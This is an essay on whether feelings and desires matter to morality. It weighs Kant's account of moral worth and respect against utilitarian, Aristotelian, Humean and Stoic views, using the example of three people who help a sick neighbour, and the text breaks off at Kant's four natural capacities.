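# Are feelings and desires irrelevant to moral life? Kant, the utilitarians and Aristotle compared

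## What would it mean for feelings and desires to be irrelevant to morality?

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about what feeling, emotion and desire have to do with acting well and being a good person. In ordinary moral thought, envy and jealousy are vices as well as emotions, and temperance seems to consist largely in keeping emotion in check. Yet love and compassion seem central to morality, and conscience works largely through guilt and shame. Carla Bagnoli, in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on morality and the emotions, compares these examples and suspects that "emotion" may cover too mixed a group of states for a single verdict. Kant's ethics, utilitarianism and Aristotle's ethics have shaped most of the debate.

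Suppose three people each cook a sick neighbour a meal, collect his prescription and stay for an hour. The first does it gladly because she likes him and enjoys being of use. The second wanted a quiet evening and dislikes sickrooms, but goes because he thinks he ought to. The third feels neither warmth nor reluctance, judges that she ought to help, and helps. Outwardly the visits are the same. If feelings and desires had no bearing on morality at all, there would be no moral difference between them. Most people think there is one, though they disagree about what it is.

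### Feeling, emotion and desire

A feeling, in the broad sense, is a felt state of pleasure or displeasure, including emotions. In the *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant defines feeling as the capacity for pleasure or displeasure at something one has in mind, and adds that pleasure gives no knowledge of its object. When someone looks at a red cloth, for example, the sensation of red contributes to her knowledge of the cloth, but her pleasure in the red shows only how the cloth affects her.

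An emotion, such as anger, pity or fear, is a felt state that is about something and presents it as good or bad. It usually has other components too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), a hiker who meets a grizzly bear appraises it as dangerous, feels his heart race, has an unpleasant experience, attends to nothing else and tends to run. Theorists disagree about which of these components make the episode fear. Kant had no exact equivalent for the word "emotion". As Uri Eran explains in *Kant's Theory of Emotion*, Kant places some of the states we call emotions under feeling and others under desire, so a question about his view of "the emotions" may need two answers.

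A desire is a state of wanting something that tends to move a person to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make some, enjoy the thought of it, keep thinking about it and judge that tea seems a good idea. Rival theories of desire are based on each of these effects. According to the most popular theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. Others identify desire with a disposition to take pleasure in the thing, with the thing's appearing good, or with attention that keeps returning to the reasons for having it.

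PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* notes that philosophers often use "desire" for any mental state that motivates. In that sense, as on the action-based theory, the unmoved helper desired to help, since she got up and went, and every action involves desire. The claim that moral action does not require desire is therefore worth arguing about only if it concerns a narrower class of wants. For Kant, that class is inclination, meaning habitual desire that depends on feeling. An inclination arises from the prospect of pleasure, whereas in other cases reason settles what to pursue and the pleasure follows. Kant calls a person's interest in the object rational only in those other cases. He also treats the will itself as the faculty of desire under the direction of reason, so he cannot mean that good people act without wanting anything.

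His question about order also shows that the description of the glad helper is incomplete. Her gladness may have led her to go next door, or she may have felt it only once she had decided to go. "Gladly" fits both cases, and much of the disagreement about her comes from people assuming different ones.

### Blind sensations or ways of seeing

How feelings could matter depends partly on what they are. On what Bagnoli calls the simple view, emotions are "blind causes", sensations with a bodily origin that move people without informing them of anything. The psychologist William James gave this approach its best-known form in *What is an Emotion?* (1884). He argued that seeing a bear sets off bodily changes such as trembling, and that fear is our feeling of those changes, whereas common sense says we tremble because we are afraid. His main argument is that if we imagine being afraid and then take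 away the quick heartbeat, shallow breathing, trembling lips and weak limbs, all that remains is a cool recognition of danger, which no one would call fear.

David Hume had already argued in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that passions carry no information, though his reasons were logical and James's were physiological. Hume held that a passion can't be false as a belief can, because it doesn't represent the world. A man's anger no more refers to an object than his thirst or his being over five feet tall does. Contradicting reason means misrepresenting something, so no passion can contradict reason, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Only a judgement that accompanies the passion can be mistaken. If someone longs for a fruit and stops on learning that it tastes bad, the mistake was in their belief about the fruit, not in the longing.

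Critics of the simple view reply that people can justify their emotions but not their sensations. An angry man can point to the other person's insulting tone, but nobody can justify the taste of chocolate. This suggests that each emotion has a built-in standard for when it is fitting. Fear fits what is dangerous, for example, and anger fits a slight. One explanation is that emotions are judgements, so my anger at you is my judgement that you have wronged me. This does not easily account for infants and animals, who feel fear but arguably do not judge that anything is the case, or for a passenger who sincerely judges that flying is safe and is terrified anyway.

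For this reason many philosophers now compare emotions to perceptions. A visitor on a glass platform over the Grand Canyon sees the drop as dangerous while judging that she is safe, much as a straight pencil can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. Bennett Helm has objected that this comparison understates how irrational her fear is. There is nothing irrational about seeing the pencil as bent, but her fear moves her to act against her own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the debate is unsettled, but that philosophers broadly agree that emotions can be appropriate or inappropriate to their objects.

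The dispute matters for morality because people assess one another's emotions and try to improve them. If the reluctant helper's reluctance is a sensation like queasiness, he can only override it or wait for it to pass. If it involves seeing a sick man's need as an imposition, it may be mistaken, a friend can tell him so, and he can come to see the visit differently. On the Aristotelian position, as Bagnoli describes it, people can educate emotions because emotions respond to judgement. She also reports the argument that praising and blaming people for their emotions would make no sense if emotions were mere sensations. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a defender of the simple view could answer that we really blame the beliefs behind the emotion, or that the practice is confused.

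Hume's version of the simple view also allows for improvement. Passions give way when the beliefs behind them change, and he thinks that repeating an action makes it easier and makes us more inclined to do it. But the passion itself contains no standard for this training to aim at. A trainer can change what a dog likes, but on Hume's account reason alone cannot settle whether the dog now likes the right things.

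An emotion can be fitting, in the sense that it suits its object, and still be morally objectionable. Amusement at a sexist joke can be both, if the joke is funny. Anyone who wants emotions to guide conduct needs to explain how fittingness relates to morality.

### Five roles that feeling and desire might have

"Irrelevant" needs the same care as "desire", because there are at least five different things to which feelings and desires might be relevant.

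Feelings and desires might be what makes outcomes good or bad. The neighbour's relief surely helps make the visit worthwhile, but the helpers have feelings too, and only the glad helper enjoys her hour. Does her enjoyment make her visit a better outcome than the reluctant helper's, even though the neighbour gains exactly as much from both?

Feelings might be a way of noticing what matters. Amélie Rorty, one of the philosophers Bagnoli discusses, argued that emotions direct attention to the features of a situation that bear on what to do. All three helpers saw that the neighbour needed a meal, but the unmoved helper might not have noticed that the neighbour was frightened.

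As motives, feelings and desires might explain why someone acts. The question here is why each helper went, and whether the reason affects how much credit the act deserves. The reluctant helper plainly did not go because he felt like it, and some people think better of him for that.

Feelings and desires might also be part of good character, which is a matter of what the person is like and not only of what he did on a single visit. Suppose all three helpers always do the right thing. We can still ask whether the one who does it gladly is a better person than the one who must force himself each time.

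Finally, feelings and desires might be a means of moral learning. A child who feels ashamed of having hurt a friend may be learning something that a lecture would not teach. The helpers presumably learned from their feelings in this way too. The reluctant one may have more to learn, so it matters to him whether twenty more visits would make him any less reluctant.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone might think that suffering is the worst thing there is and still think pity is a bad motive, because it favours the suffering we can see. Someone else might trust pity to detect need but not to decide what to do next, since pity for a neighbour doesn't show whether a stranger needs help more. A philosopher can also deny that feeling adds to the credit for a particular act and still think that nobody becomes decent without it. To show that feelings and desires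 are irrelevant to morality, one would have to exclude them from all five roles. Treating them as a danger does not exclude them, because a danger has to be managed. When Bernard Williams complained in the 1960s that moral philosophers mentioned emotion mainly as a motive for backsliding, he was describing a low opinion of emotion that still gave it some importance.

### Kant, the utilitarians and Aristotle

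Kant (1724–1804) held that moral requirements come from reason and bind everyone who can reason, whatever they want. The basic test is whether the principle behind an action could serve as a law for everybody. Kant distinguished an act's legality, its agreement with the law whatever the motive, from its morality, which requires that the idea of duty be the motive. The three visits are equal in legality, but their moral worth, the credit an act earns for why the person did it, depends on what moved each helper. Inclination has no place in the foundations of Kant's theory, but he set out a separate subject, "moral anthropology", which covers whatever in human nature helps or hinders people in living by moral laws, including the education of the young.

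Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally. For the classical utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain, so feeling is all that makes an outcome good. Many later utilitarians instead define well-being as the satisfaction of desire. A desire is satisfied, in their sense, when what a person wants comes about, even if she never hears of it and feels nothing. In the standard form of either version, whether helping was right depends on its consequences, not on the helper's motive.

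Aristotle (384–322 BC) began by asking what a good human life is and which virtues it requires. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes a virtue of character as a settled disposition both to act well and to feel anger, fear and pleasure at the right things and to the right degree. A person who acts rightly against contrary desires has continence, which Aristotle ranks below virtue. The reluctant helper therefore still lacks virtue, which he would acquire by habituation, that is, by helping people repeatedly until he does it willingly.

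### The Stoics and the sentimentalists

The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, are the usual example of philosophers who wanted to eliminate emotion. They thought emotions were false judgements. They held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. Health, money and reputation are "indifferent", reasonable to prefer but no part of what makes a life go well. Fear, grief and craving are judgements that such things are truly good or bad, so a wise person would be free of them, a condition the Stoics called *apatheia*. (Kant later took over the word "apathy" for an ideal of his own.) But the Stoic sage would still have three "good feelings", which rest on true judgements: joy in what is really good, caution about what is really bad, and a wish for the good that includes goodwill towards other people. Distress alone has no good counterpart, because nothing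 truly bad can happen to the wise. A sage at the neighbour's bedside would feel no pity, which the Stoics classed as a kind of distress, but would wish him well, and to that extent would differ from the unmoved helper. James overlooked these good feelings when he remarked that a life without emotion "seems to have been the ideal of ancient sages".

Hume held the reverse combination, since he thought passions blind but still based morality on them. He argued that moral views influence conduct, or there would be no point in teaching them, and that reason alone never moves anyone to act, so moral distinctions cannot come from reason alone. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, he wrote that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of", and that to find a character virtuous is to feel a particular kind of satisfaction in contemplating it. Feeling therefore does more than help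 us notice what matters, because the feeling is itself the approval. An obvious objection is that feelings are partial. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, yet we do not think kindness any less a virtue in a distant country. Hume replied in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* that we correct for our position by taking up "steady and general points of view", as we allow for distance when we judge a face seen from twenty paces. A loyal servant may stir more affection in us than Brutus does in a history book, but we still do not call the servant the better man. Hume admitted that we sometimes correct only our language, while our feelings stay the same. His friend Adam Smith gave reason a larger role in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith thought it absurd to derive our first perceptions of right and wrong from reason, but he held that we use reason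 to form general rules from many such perceptions, because our immediate feelings change with health and mood. For judging our own conduct, he proposed the standpoint of an imagined "impartial and well-informed spectator", to whom we can appeal when the people around us have judged us wrongly.

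## Does Kant deny moral worth to kindness that comes from sympathy?

Yes, Kant denies moral worth to kindness if sympathy is the only thing that moves the person to be kind. He argues for this in the first section of the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He thinks a good will is the only thing that is good without limitation. Intelligence, courage and health can all serve bad ends, and a villain's cool head makes him both more dangerous and more abominable. To find out what a good will is, Kant looks at people who do what duty requires and asks what moved them.

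### Kant's examples

A merchant charges everyone the same price, even a child, so his customers are served honestly. But where there is a lot of trade, fair prices are good for business, and Kant sees no reason to think the merchant acts on principle or out of love for his customers. This is an easy case because the merchant has no wish to deal fairly for its own sake.

It is harder to tell what moves someone who already wants to do what duty requires. Kant holds that staying alive is a duty, but nearly everyone also wants to live. The anxious care that most people take of their lives comes from that wish, so in his view it has no moral content. He contrasts them with a man who has lost all taste for life through misfortune and hopeless grief. The man wishes he were dead but keeps himself alive from duty, not from inclination or fear. His maxim, the principle on which he acts, does have moral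 content.

Kant's next example, the controversial one, is of people who take an inner gratification in spreading joy around them, with no thought of vanity or advantage. He says their actions conform to duty and are amiable but have "no true moral worth". He compares sympathy to the desire for honour, which deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem" when it happens to serve the common good.

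Kant next imagines the same man so absorbed in his own grief that other people's distress no longer moves him, though he can still help them. The man forces himself out of this indifference and helps solely from duty. Kant says his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time.

Finally, Kant describes an honest man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's sufferings, perhaps because he bears his own patiently and expects the same of everyone else. If this man helps from duty, he gives himself a far higher worth than a good-natured temperament could have. Kant is comparing a character with a temperament, not ranking cold people above warm ones, so a warm man who helped from duty would have the same higher worth.

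Kant thinks the sympathetic man's acts are right and likeable, and that people should praise and encourage them, but he withholds esteem for the principle behind them. Kant also doesn't think an act must be unselfish to have moral worth. He thinks we have an indirect duty to look after our own happiness, since miserable people are more easily tempted to do wrong. A man with gout may prefer enjoying food and drink to an uncertain hope of health. But if he looks after himself because he ought to, his conduct has moral worth even though he is the one who benefits.

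Nearly everyone distinguishes between doing the right thing and deserving credit for it. Nomy Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, imagines two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant urged her to. The givers do not deserve the same praise, even though their gifts are equally desirable. Kant would agree about the second giver, but he and most of his critics disagree about the one who gives out of compassion.

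### Practical and pathological love

Kant uses the examples to explain the biblical commands to love one's neighbour and even one's enemy. Nobody can feel affection on command, but scripture can command beneficence from duty, which is possible even towards someone we cannot help disliking. Kant calls this practical love, and he locates it in the will and in principles of action. The reluctant helper therefore loves his neighbour practically. Kant calls love as a feeling "pathological", from the Greek *pathos*, meaning that it depends on how someone affects us, not that it is diseased.

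This is a good reason to deny that anyone has a duty to feel affection at a given moment, but Kant needs a further argument to deny credit to those who do feel it and act on it.

### Why sympathy gets it right only by luck

In the preface to the *Groundwork*, Kant writes that a morally good act must not only conform to the moral law but also be done for the sake of the law, since otherwise the conformity is "only contingent and precarious". One way to set out the argument is that moral worth is credit for having done the right thing, and people earn it only if it is no accident that they did so. Someone who acts from inclination aims at whatever the inclination is for, such as profit, honour or another person's smile. Whether that is the right thing to aim at depends on the circumstances, so if the person does the right thing, it is by luck.

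Suppose the sick neighbour begs the glad helper to get him a second box of strong painkillers by giving the pharmacist a false name. The same sympathy that led her to visit him now gives her a motive to lie. If she refuses, something other than sympathy must have stopped her.

"Contingent" and "precarious" are different complaints, but Kant runs them together. Conformity to the moral law is precarious if inclination is unreliable, and Kant predicts that motives other than the moral one will occasionally produce acts that conform to the law but more often produce acts that violate it. That is hard to believe about sympathetic people, and in any case reliability isn't what matters. Arpaly asks us to imagine a world in which an invisible hand ensures that the profit motive always leads to right actions. Kant's merchant would be perfectly reliable there, but we would still feel that he does right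 by accident. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and happens to read a superb novel, though his reasons for choosing it have nothing to do with what makes it good.

Kant's one surviving complaint is about contingency. The merchant charges even a child the normal price for the sake of profit, which has nothing to do with why charging it is right. This complaint applies much less obviously to sympathy. Someone moved by sympathy brings a neighbour a meal because the neighbour needs it, and that need seems to be what makes the act right. Kant treats the two motives alike, and this is the weakest step in his argument.

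Kant's view of feeling helps to explain his position. He held that we learn nothing about an object from the pleasure we take in it, and his friend of humanity delights in other people's contentment "insofar as it is their own work". This man seems to want a pleasant experience, which other people's happiness happens to supply. If sympathy is instead a way of seeing that someone needs help, as many philosophers of emotion now think, this description is unfair to most sympathetic people. Kant could still appeal to the case of the painkillers, because seeing that someone is in need does not settle what one ought to do about it, and sympathy by itself includes no check on whether the help is permissible.

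Kant gives a second argument after the examples. He claims that an act from duty gets its worth from its maxim and not from the result it aims at, because other causes could have produced the same result without the will of a rational being. A delivery service could have fed the neighbour, and a change in the weather might have cheered him up. Kant thinks moral esteem belongs only to what a rational will alone can supply, which is acting from respect for the moral law itself. This argument counts against sympathy only if sympathetic people earn credit through the good they bring about. Someone who thinks they earn it by caring about the neighbour can agree with Kant that they would deserve the same credit if the meal had never reached him.

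### Worth that does not depend on temperament

Kant's example of the cold man supports an argument from fairness. People do not choose whether they are warm or cold by temperament. Kant had already argued that if a "stepmotherly nature" left someone without the means to carry out any of his good intentions, and he achieved nothing despite doing everything in his power, his good will would keep its full worth. It would be odd if bad luck with temperament could reduce a person's moral worth when bad luck with resources could not. So moral worth must be open to people of any temperament, and its source must be something they all have. For Kant that is the capacity to recognise a moral requirement and act on it.

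As it stands, this argument shows that sympathy cannot be necessary for moral worth, but not that it is never sufficient. People might be able to earn moral worth through either sympathy or duty, in which case the cold man could still earn it through duty. Kant's best answer is that warm people would then get part of their moral worth as a gift from nature, much as some people get good looks.

But the capacity to act from duty may be no more evenly distributed than sympathy. Kant describes the man who no longer loves his life as "strong of soul", and he supposes that the cold man may have special gifts of patience and endurance. Presumably he would say that such gifts make it easier to act from duty but deserve no moral credit themselves. A defender of sympathy could likewise say that being born with a warm heart makes it easier to care about people, and that the credit is for caring.

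### When duty and sympathy are both present

Kant's examples leave out what is probably the most common case. Suppose the glad helper likes her neighbour and also believes that she ought to help him, and that either motive alone would have been enough for her to visit him. Philosophers call such an act overdetermined. Does her visit have moral worth?

*Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth* (Gary Banham, 2011) summarises a 1979 paper in which Henson says that we might mean either of two things when we say that an act has moral worth. We might be awarding something like a battle citation, which a person can earn only by winning a significant fight against evil. Or we might be writing something like a fitness report, which states that the person was in good moral condition at the time. An officer can earn an excellent fitness report even in peacetime.

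By the battle-citation standard, the glad helper's visit has no moral worth, because her sympathy already inclined her to do her duty and she had nothing to overcome. Henson believed that Kant used this standard in the *Groundwork*, mainly because the friend of humanity earns moral worth only after his sympathy has gone. The standard is less harsh than it sounds because, as Henson pointed out, Kant does not say there that we *ought* to perform acts with moral worth. Similarly, we can honour a soldier for bravery without wishing for more battles. Friedrich Schiller's joke that a good Kantian should learn to despise his friends therefore fails as a criticism of Kant. It depends on both the claim that inclination cancels moral worth and the claim that acting without moral worth is a moral failing. Henson found only the first claim in the *Groundwork* and only the second in Kant's later *Doctrine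 of Virtue*, where some duties require a person to adopt a certain end and so cannot be performed from any other motive. He concluded that the two works are inconsistent, because Kant had not paid enough attention to overdetermined acts.

By the fitness-report standard, an act has moral worth if the motive of duty was present and would have been enough by itself. To apply this to the glad helper, we can suppose that she had quarrelled with her neighbour last week and no longer liked them. If she would still have gone out of duty, her visit has moral worth, and her gladness doesn't detract from it.

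Barbara Herman replied in 1981 that Henson's test still leaves room for luck. Suppose the helper would have gone to help even after the quarrel, when she felt nothing either way, but would have left the neighbour to manage if a friend had offered her a concert ticket for that evening. Her sense of duty is enough only when nothing opposes it. She passes Henson's test, yet on the actual evening she did the right thing partly because her other wishes happened not to get in the way. One could instead require a sense of duty that would defeat any contrary inclination. But as Banham explains in *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011), this would make the worth of a single act the same thing as virtue, and people of middling character surely sometimes do things with moral worth.

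Herman's own proposal is to ask which motive the helper acted on. A person can have a motive without acting on it. For example, someone may know that cycling to work is both cheap and healthy, but cycle only because it is cheap. The helper's visit has moral worth if she went because it was the right thing to do, however glad she was to go. Going because she likes him would not give the visit moral worth, even if she would otherwise have gone out of duty.

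In the second case, her sense of duty may still serve as what Herman calls a limiting condition. The helper acts on her affection only as long as what it suggests is permissible, and she would not have lied to the pharmacist. Decent people presumably act this way most of the time, because most of what anyone does is merely permitted and so cannot be done from duty. Critics who wanted Kant to see moral value in affection will not be satisfied that he merely allows it. But the limiting condition does address the worry that sympathetic people do right only by luck.

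Herman's reading fits the text better than Henson's. She takes the grieving man as an example of one person whose motive changes. Until now he has helped only because he enjoyed it, so this is his first act with moral worth, and nothing follows about people who had both motives all along. Kant also says that acting from duty means setting aside the *influence* of inclination, which a person can do while still having the inclination. In passages from his later book on religion, quoted in Keith Simmons's *Kant on Moral Worth* (1989), he holds that good and bad people alike have both the moral incentive and the incentive of self-love, and differ in which one they make the condition of the other. So if an inclination destroyed moral worth just by being present, hardly any human act would have moral worth.

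Herman's proposal still faces a philosophical difficulty. In *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, Benjamin Ferguson reports Noa Latham's objection that we cannot make sense of someone who has several motives for an act but is moved by only one of them. Latham concludes that we have to take the *Groundwork* at face value. The cyclist example suggests that we can make sense of such a person, but it does not show what makes it true that she rides for the money and not for her health. If that depends on what she would have done if either the money or the health benefit had been missing, Herman's test starts to look like Henson's.

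Simmons thinks that Henson and Herman make the same mistake. Both treat duty as a pull that can be stronger or weaker than other pulls, whereas for Kant people adopt principles, and adopting a principle is not a matter of degree. A helper who visits someone out of a sense of duty, but would have gone to a concert instead if there had been one, is really acting on the principle "I shall help him unless something better comes up". That is not a moral principle, so her visit has no moral worth.

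Simmons also separates the worth of an act from the worth of a person. An act has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. A person has moral worth on a given occasion if she has adopted the moral principle, whether or not it moves her then. This distinction matters because helping others is what Kant calls an imperfect duty, which requires us to make other people's happiness one of our aims but lets us decide when to help and how much. If a mother with that commitment feeds her child simply out of love, she has moral worth even though her act does not. If the glad helper is committed in the same way, she can go next door out of affection and still have moral worth as a person.

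This removes most of the harshness from Kant's view, but Simmons's argument contains a tension. He allows that someone who has truly adopted the moral principle may fail to act on it through weakness. It is then hard to see why giving in to the concert must prove that the helper's principle contained an exception, since she might just have been weak.

### Is it enough to care about what makes the act right?

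Henson, Herman and Simmons all think that moral worth comes from doing something because it is one's duty. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe this as one of two main camps. Philosophers in the other camp think that an act has moral worth when the person does it because of the features that make it right. If the visit is right because the neighbour is ill, hungry and alone, then on this view a helper moved by those facts deserves credit, whether or not she thinks about duty. This view is appealing partly because thinking about duty can seem to spoil an act. *About the Groundwork* gives the example of someone who visits a friend in hospital solely because it is the right thing to do.

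Arpaly argues that a desire to do what is right is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral worth. To show that it is not sufficient, she imagines Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. Ron would love to kill Tamara, but he holds back because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing only by accident, since her being Jewish isn't why it would be wrong to kill her.

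Kantians can fairly reply that Ron's principle would allow him to kill anyone else he wanted to, and could not be a law for everybody. He is acting on what he takes to be the moral law, not on the moral law itself. Arpaly partly anticipates this reply. She allows that a desire to do right might be enough for moral worth when it comes with knowledge of what is right, and uses a different case to show that such a desire is not necessary.

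In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and that stealing is wrong. He looks for an excuse not to report Jim, finds none and decides to turn him in. When the chance comes, he cannot go through with it. He decides that he is weak and may as well give up on being good.

Whether Huck deserves credit depends on what stopped him from betraying Jim. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought it was soft-heartedness, a mere inability to bear the sight of a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that if Bennett is right, Huck did something good by accident. But she prefers a reading in which weeks of talking with Jim have led Huck to see him as a person like himself. At one point Huck surprises himself by apologising to Jim, which his society would have found unthinkable. If Huck cannot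 betray Jim because Jim is a person, then he acts for the reason that makes his act right, even though he sincerely believes it is wrong.

A Kantian might answer that Huck's act still depended on luck. His convictions nearly led him to hand Jim over, and he might have handed over a runaway he had not come to know. Arpaly's invisible hand answers part of this objection, since a motive can be fragile without its success being an accident. She also thinks credit varies with the depth of a person's concern, and Huck's was deep enough to overcome what he had been taught. She contrasts him with Joseph Goebbels, whose diaries record attacks of compassion for the victims of Nazism, which he regarded as weakness and suppressed fairly easily. Suppose one evening he had been too tired to resist his compassion and had let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he had acted for the same reason as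 Huck, he would deserve almost no praise, because his concern was so shallow.

Arpaly's idea of depth explains Kant's examples differently. The man who keeps helping others through his grief deserves more credit than someone who helps only in good times. Kant thinks this is because his motive has changed. Arpaly thinks his motive may be the same as before, and that acting on it despite his grief shows how much he cares. Her account is less favourable to the naturally cold man. If he has to force himself to help even at the best of times, his concern for people seems half-hearted. But she adds that Kant tells us too little about him to be sure, because people can care deeply without feeling warm.

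This seems the better account of the grieving man, since we hardly need a new motive to explain why he keeps helping others. It also makes a desire central to moral worth, because Arpaly defines moral concern as wanting, for its own sake, that people do what is in fact right. This is closer to Kant's view than it sounds, since he agrees that a person who acts from duty wants to do so, but denies that the want has to come from feeling.

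Julia Markovits's *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010) defends the similar view that an act has moral worth when a person's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons why she ought to do it. Markovits argues that this account counts against utilitarianism. One possible argument is that if the visit is right only because it produces more well-being overall than the alternatives, then a helper who thinks only of her neighbour's hunger is not acting for the reason that makes it right. A utilitarian who accepted Markovits's account would then have to deny that her visit has moral worth, much as Kant seems to deny it to help given from sympathy.

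Kantians are still replying to the case of Huck. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) argues that Huck is no counterexample, because he acts from an implicit commitment to the principle of humanity, Kant's requirement that we treat people as ends and never merely as means. This would explain why we admire him. But if someone can act from duty while believing that he is doing wrong, then acting from duty no longer involves thinking that one's act is right, and Kant and Arpaly disagree about little except what to call the motive.

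In *The Motive of Duty and Kantian Moral Worth*, Samuel Kahn defends Kant without relying on luck. He argues that acting from duty has special worth because it is an instance of good willing, and only a good will is good unconditionally. Sympathy is usually good, but its value on a given occasion depends on what it leads a person to do, as the painkiller example shows. Kant labels a second and a third proposition in his argument but never identifies the first, and Kahn suggests that it is Kant's opening sentence about the good will. This is probably the Kantian's safest defence. But it rests on the claim that only a good will is unconditionally good, and Arpaly uses "good will" to mean the kind of concern that Huck has for Jim. She could accept Kahn's argument word for word and still give Huck the credit.

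### Kant's verdict on the three helpers

Kant would say that all three helpers did the right thing. The reluctant helper's visit has moral worth if he went because he thought he ought to, and not because he feared what the other neighbours would say. The unmoved helper resembles Kant's cold man. She helped because she judged that she ought to, so her visit has moral worth too.

The moral worth of the glad helper's visit depends on her motive. If she went next door because she likes her neighbour and enjoys being of use, the visit has no moral worth, although Kant would praise her for it and encourage her to do it again. If she went because she ought to, and was glad to be going, her visit has the same worth as the others, unless Henson is right that Kant awards moral worth like a battle citation, only to people who had to struggle against their inclinations. Kant does say that obstacles make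 a good will shine more brightly, but on Herman's reading the reluctant helper's reluctance only makes his motive easier to see and doesn't add to the credit he deserves.

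## Which feelings does Kant think morality needs?

Kant holds that inclination cannot give an act moral worth, but he thinks people need some feelings to be moral. They have to feel respect for the moral law to act from duty, and they need certain emotional capacities to be aware of having duties at all. He also thinks they have a duty to develop their sympathy.

### How respect works

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argues that an act has legality but not morality if someone does what the moral law requires only because she already had a feeling that moved her to do it. Respect must therefore be a feeling produced by awareness of the law, rather than a fondness for morality that some people happen to have. Kant thinks nobody can explain how a law alone can move us, since this is the same insoluble problem as how a free will is possible. He asks instead what effect recognising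 the law must have on a being with feelings and desires.

The first effect is painful. Our desires move us before we have thought about morality, and Kant distinguishes two forms of the resulting self-regard. Self-love is fondness for oneself and one's own satisfaction. Self-conceit goes further and treats one's own wants as an unconditional principle. The reluctant helper shows self-love when he wants a quiet evening, and self-conceit if he thinks that wanting it settles the matter, whatever the neighbour needs. Recognising his duty only limits his self-love, since he may still have his quiet evenings when duty permits. But it destroys his self-conceit, because Kant thinks nobody has any personal worth to claim before his will agrees with the moral law.

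Kant infers the pain, which he calls humiliation, from the claim that all inclination rests on feeling. If it does, whatever thwarts our inclinations must also cause an unpleasant feeling. He thinks this may be the only case in which we can know, before any experience, how a thought will affect someone's pleasure or displeasure.

Respect accompanies humiliation, because we cannot feel humbled by something without recognising it as above us. The French writer Fontenelle said that he bowed before a great man but that his mind did not bow. Kant adds that his own mind does bow, whether he likes it or not, before a humble, plain man whose character is more upright than his. The man's example proves that people can obey the moral law. Kant says we resent this and look for faults in such people, sometimes even after they are dead. But anyone who has given up his self-conceit also finds the law elevating,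 because the constraint comes from his own reason.

Kant explains how respect becomes an incentive by comparing it to taking a weight off one side of a pair of scales. "Whatever diminishes the obstacles to an activity furthers this activity itself", he writes. Once the reluctant helper stops treating his wish for a quiet evening as decisive, the thought that he ought to go counts for more. God cannot feel respect, because it presupposes desires that might resist the law. Respect only helps people to make the law their own principle, and does not determine which acts are right.

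Ware (2014), in *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation*, asks whether the pain of respect comes too late to move anyone to do their duty. A driver who wants to speed slows down when he sees a police officer. He dislikes having to slow down, but he feels this only after he has decided, so it cannot be why he did it. The pain of respect may be similar. Ware answers that the humiliation in respect differs from the driver's frustration because it is reproach for having treated our wants as a law. When we see that we did this freely, we also see that we can act independently of our wants, and Ware thinks this discovery is a kind of self-respect that can motivate us. He compares self-conceit to the illusion that makes the moon look larger near the horizon. Our desires come first and keep returning, so our own happiness looks large, and we mistake this apparent size for authority.

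Few people remember ever feeling humiliated by the moral law. Ware replies that Kant is describing what must be true of any being with reason and feelings, whether or not a particular person notices it. He also points to Kant's example of someone who confesses to a wrong that only he knows about, despite his vanity and his dislike of the person he wronged. Confessing is painful at first and then strengthens him. Many people will recognise this experience, but it supports only the claim that people sometimes feel this way, whereas Kant thinks they must.

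### Does the feeling move us, or the recognition?

Interpreters disagree about whether the feeling of respect motivates us to act morally. Andrews Reath holds that recognising the moral law's authority moves us, and that the feeling is the effect of this recognition on our inclinations. Richard McCarty agrees that recognition comes first but thinks that it moves us only by producing a feeling, which may be stronger or weaker than the feelings opposed to it. On Reath's view, the unmoved helper's judgement that she ought to help was enough to make her leave home and do so. McCarty would say that the judgement worked by making her feel respect, and that she might have stayed at home if she had wanted to badly enough.

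Reath can cite Kant's claims that the law must determine the will directly and that respect is not a motive to morality but "morality itself subjectively considered as a motive". McCarty can cite a sentence in which Kant calls respect both a feeling and the only moral motive. Kant also says later that we have a duty to strengthen our moral feeling, which would be odd if the feeling did nothing.

Ware objects that Reath describes the painful side of respect but leaves out the elevating side. Critics of McCarty say that if the strongest feeling always wins, there is no room for free choice. Ware agrees with McCarty that recognition alone is not enough, but instead of pressing the critics' objection, he thinks that a contest of forces describes moral motivation only from the outside. The helper herself sees that something matters more than her evening, rather than experiencing one push overcoming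 another.

Kant's account of the scales does not settle the dispute, because Reath can accept that humiliation weakens the inclinations without accepting that it supplies a motive. But on both readings, no human being acts from duty without feeling respect, so the helper who seemed unmoved must have felt it too.

Pinzan argues in *The Feeling of Respect and Morality for the Finite Rational Being* that beings like us also need the feeling of respect to recognise fully the absolute value of the moral law. This is hard to reconcile with Kant's statement that respect plays no part in judging actions, unless appreciating how much the law matters is different from knowing what it requires.

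### Four capacities that nobody can have a duty to acquire

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), the introduction to his *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant says that people can have duties only if they already have four natural capacities: moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and respect for oneself.

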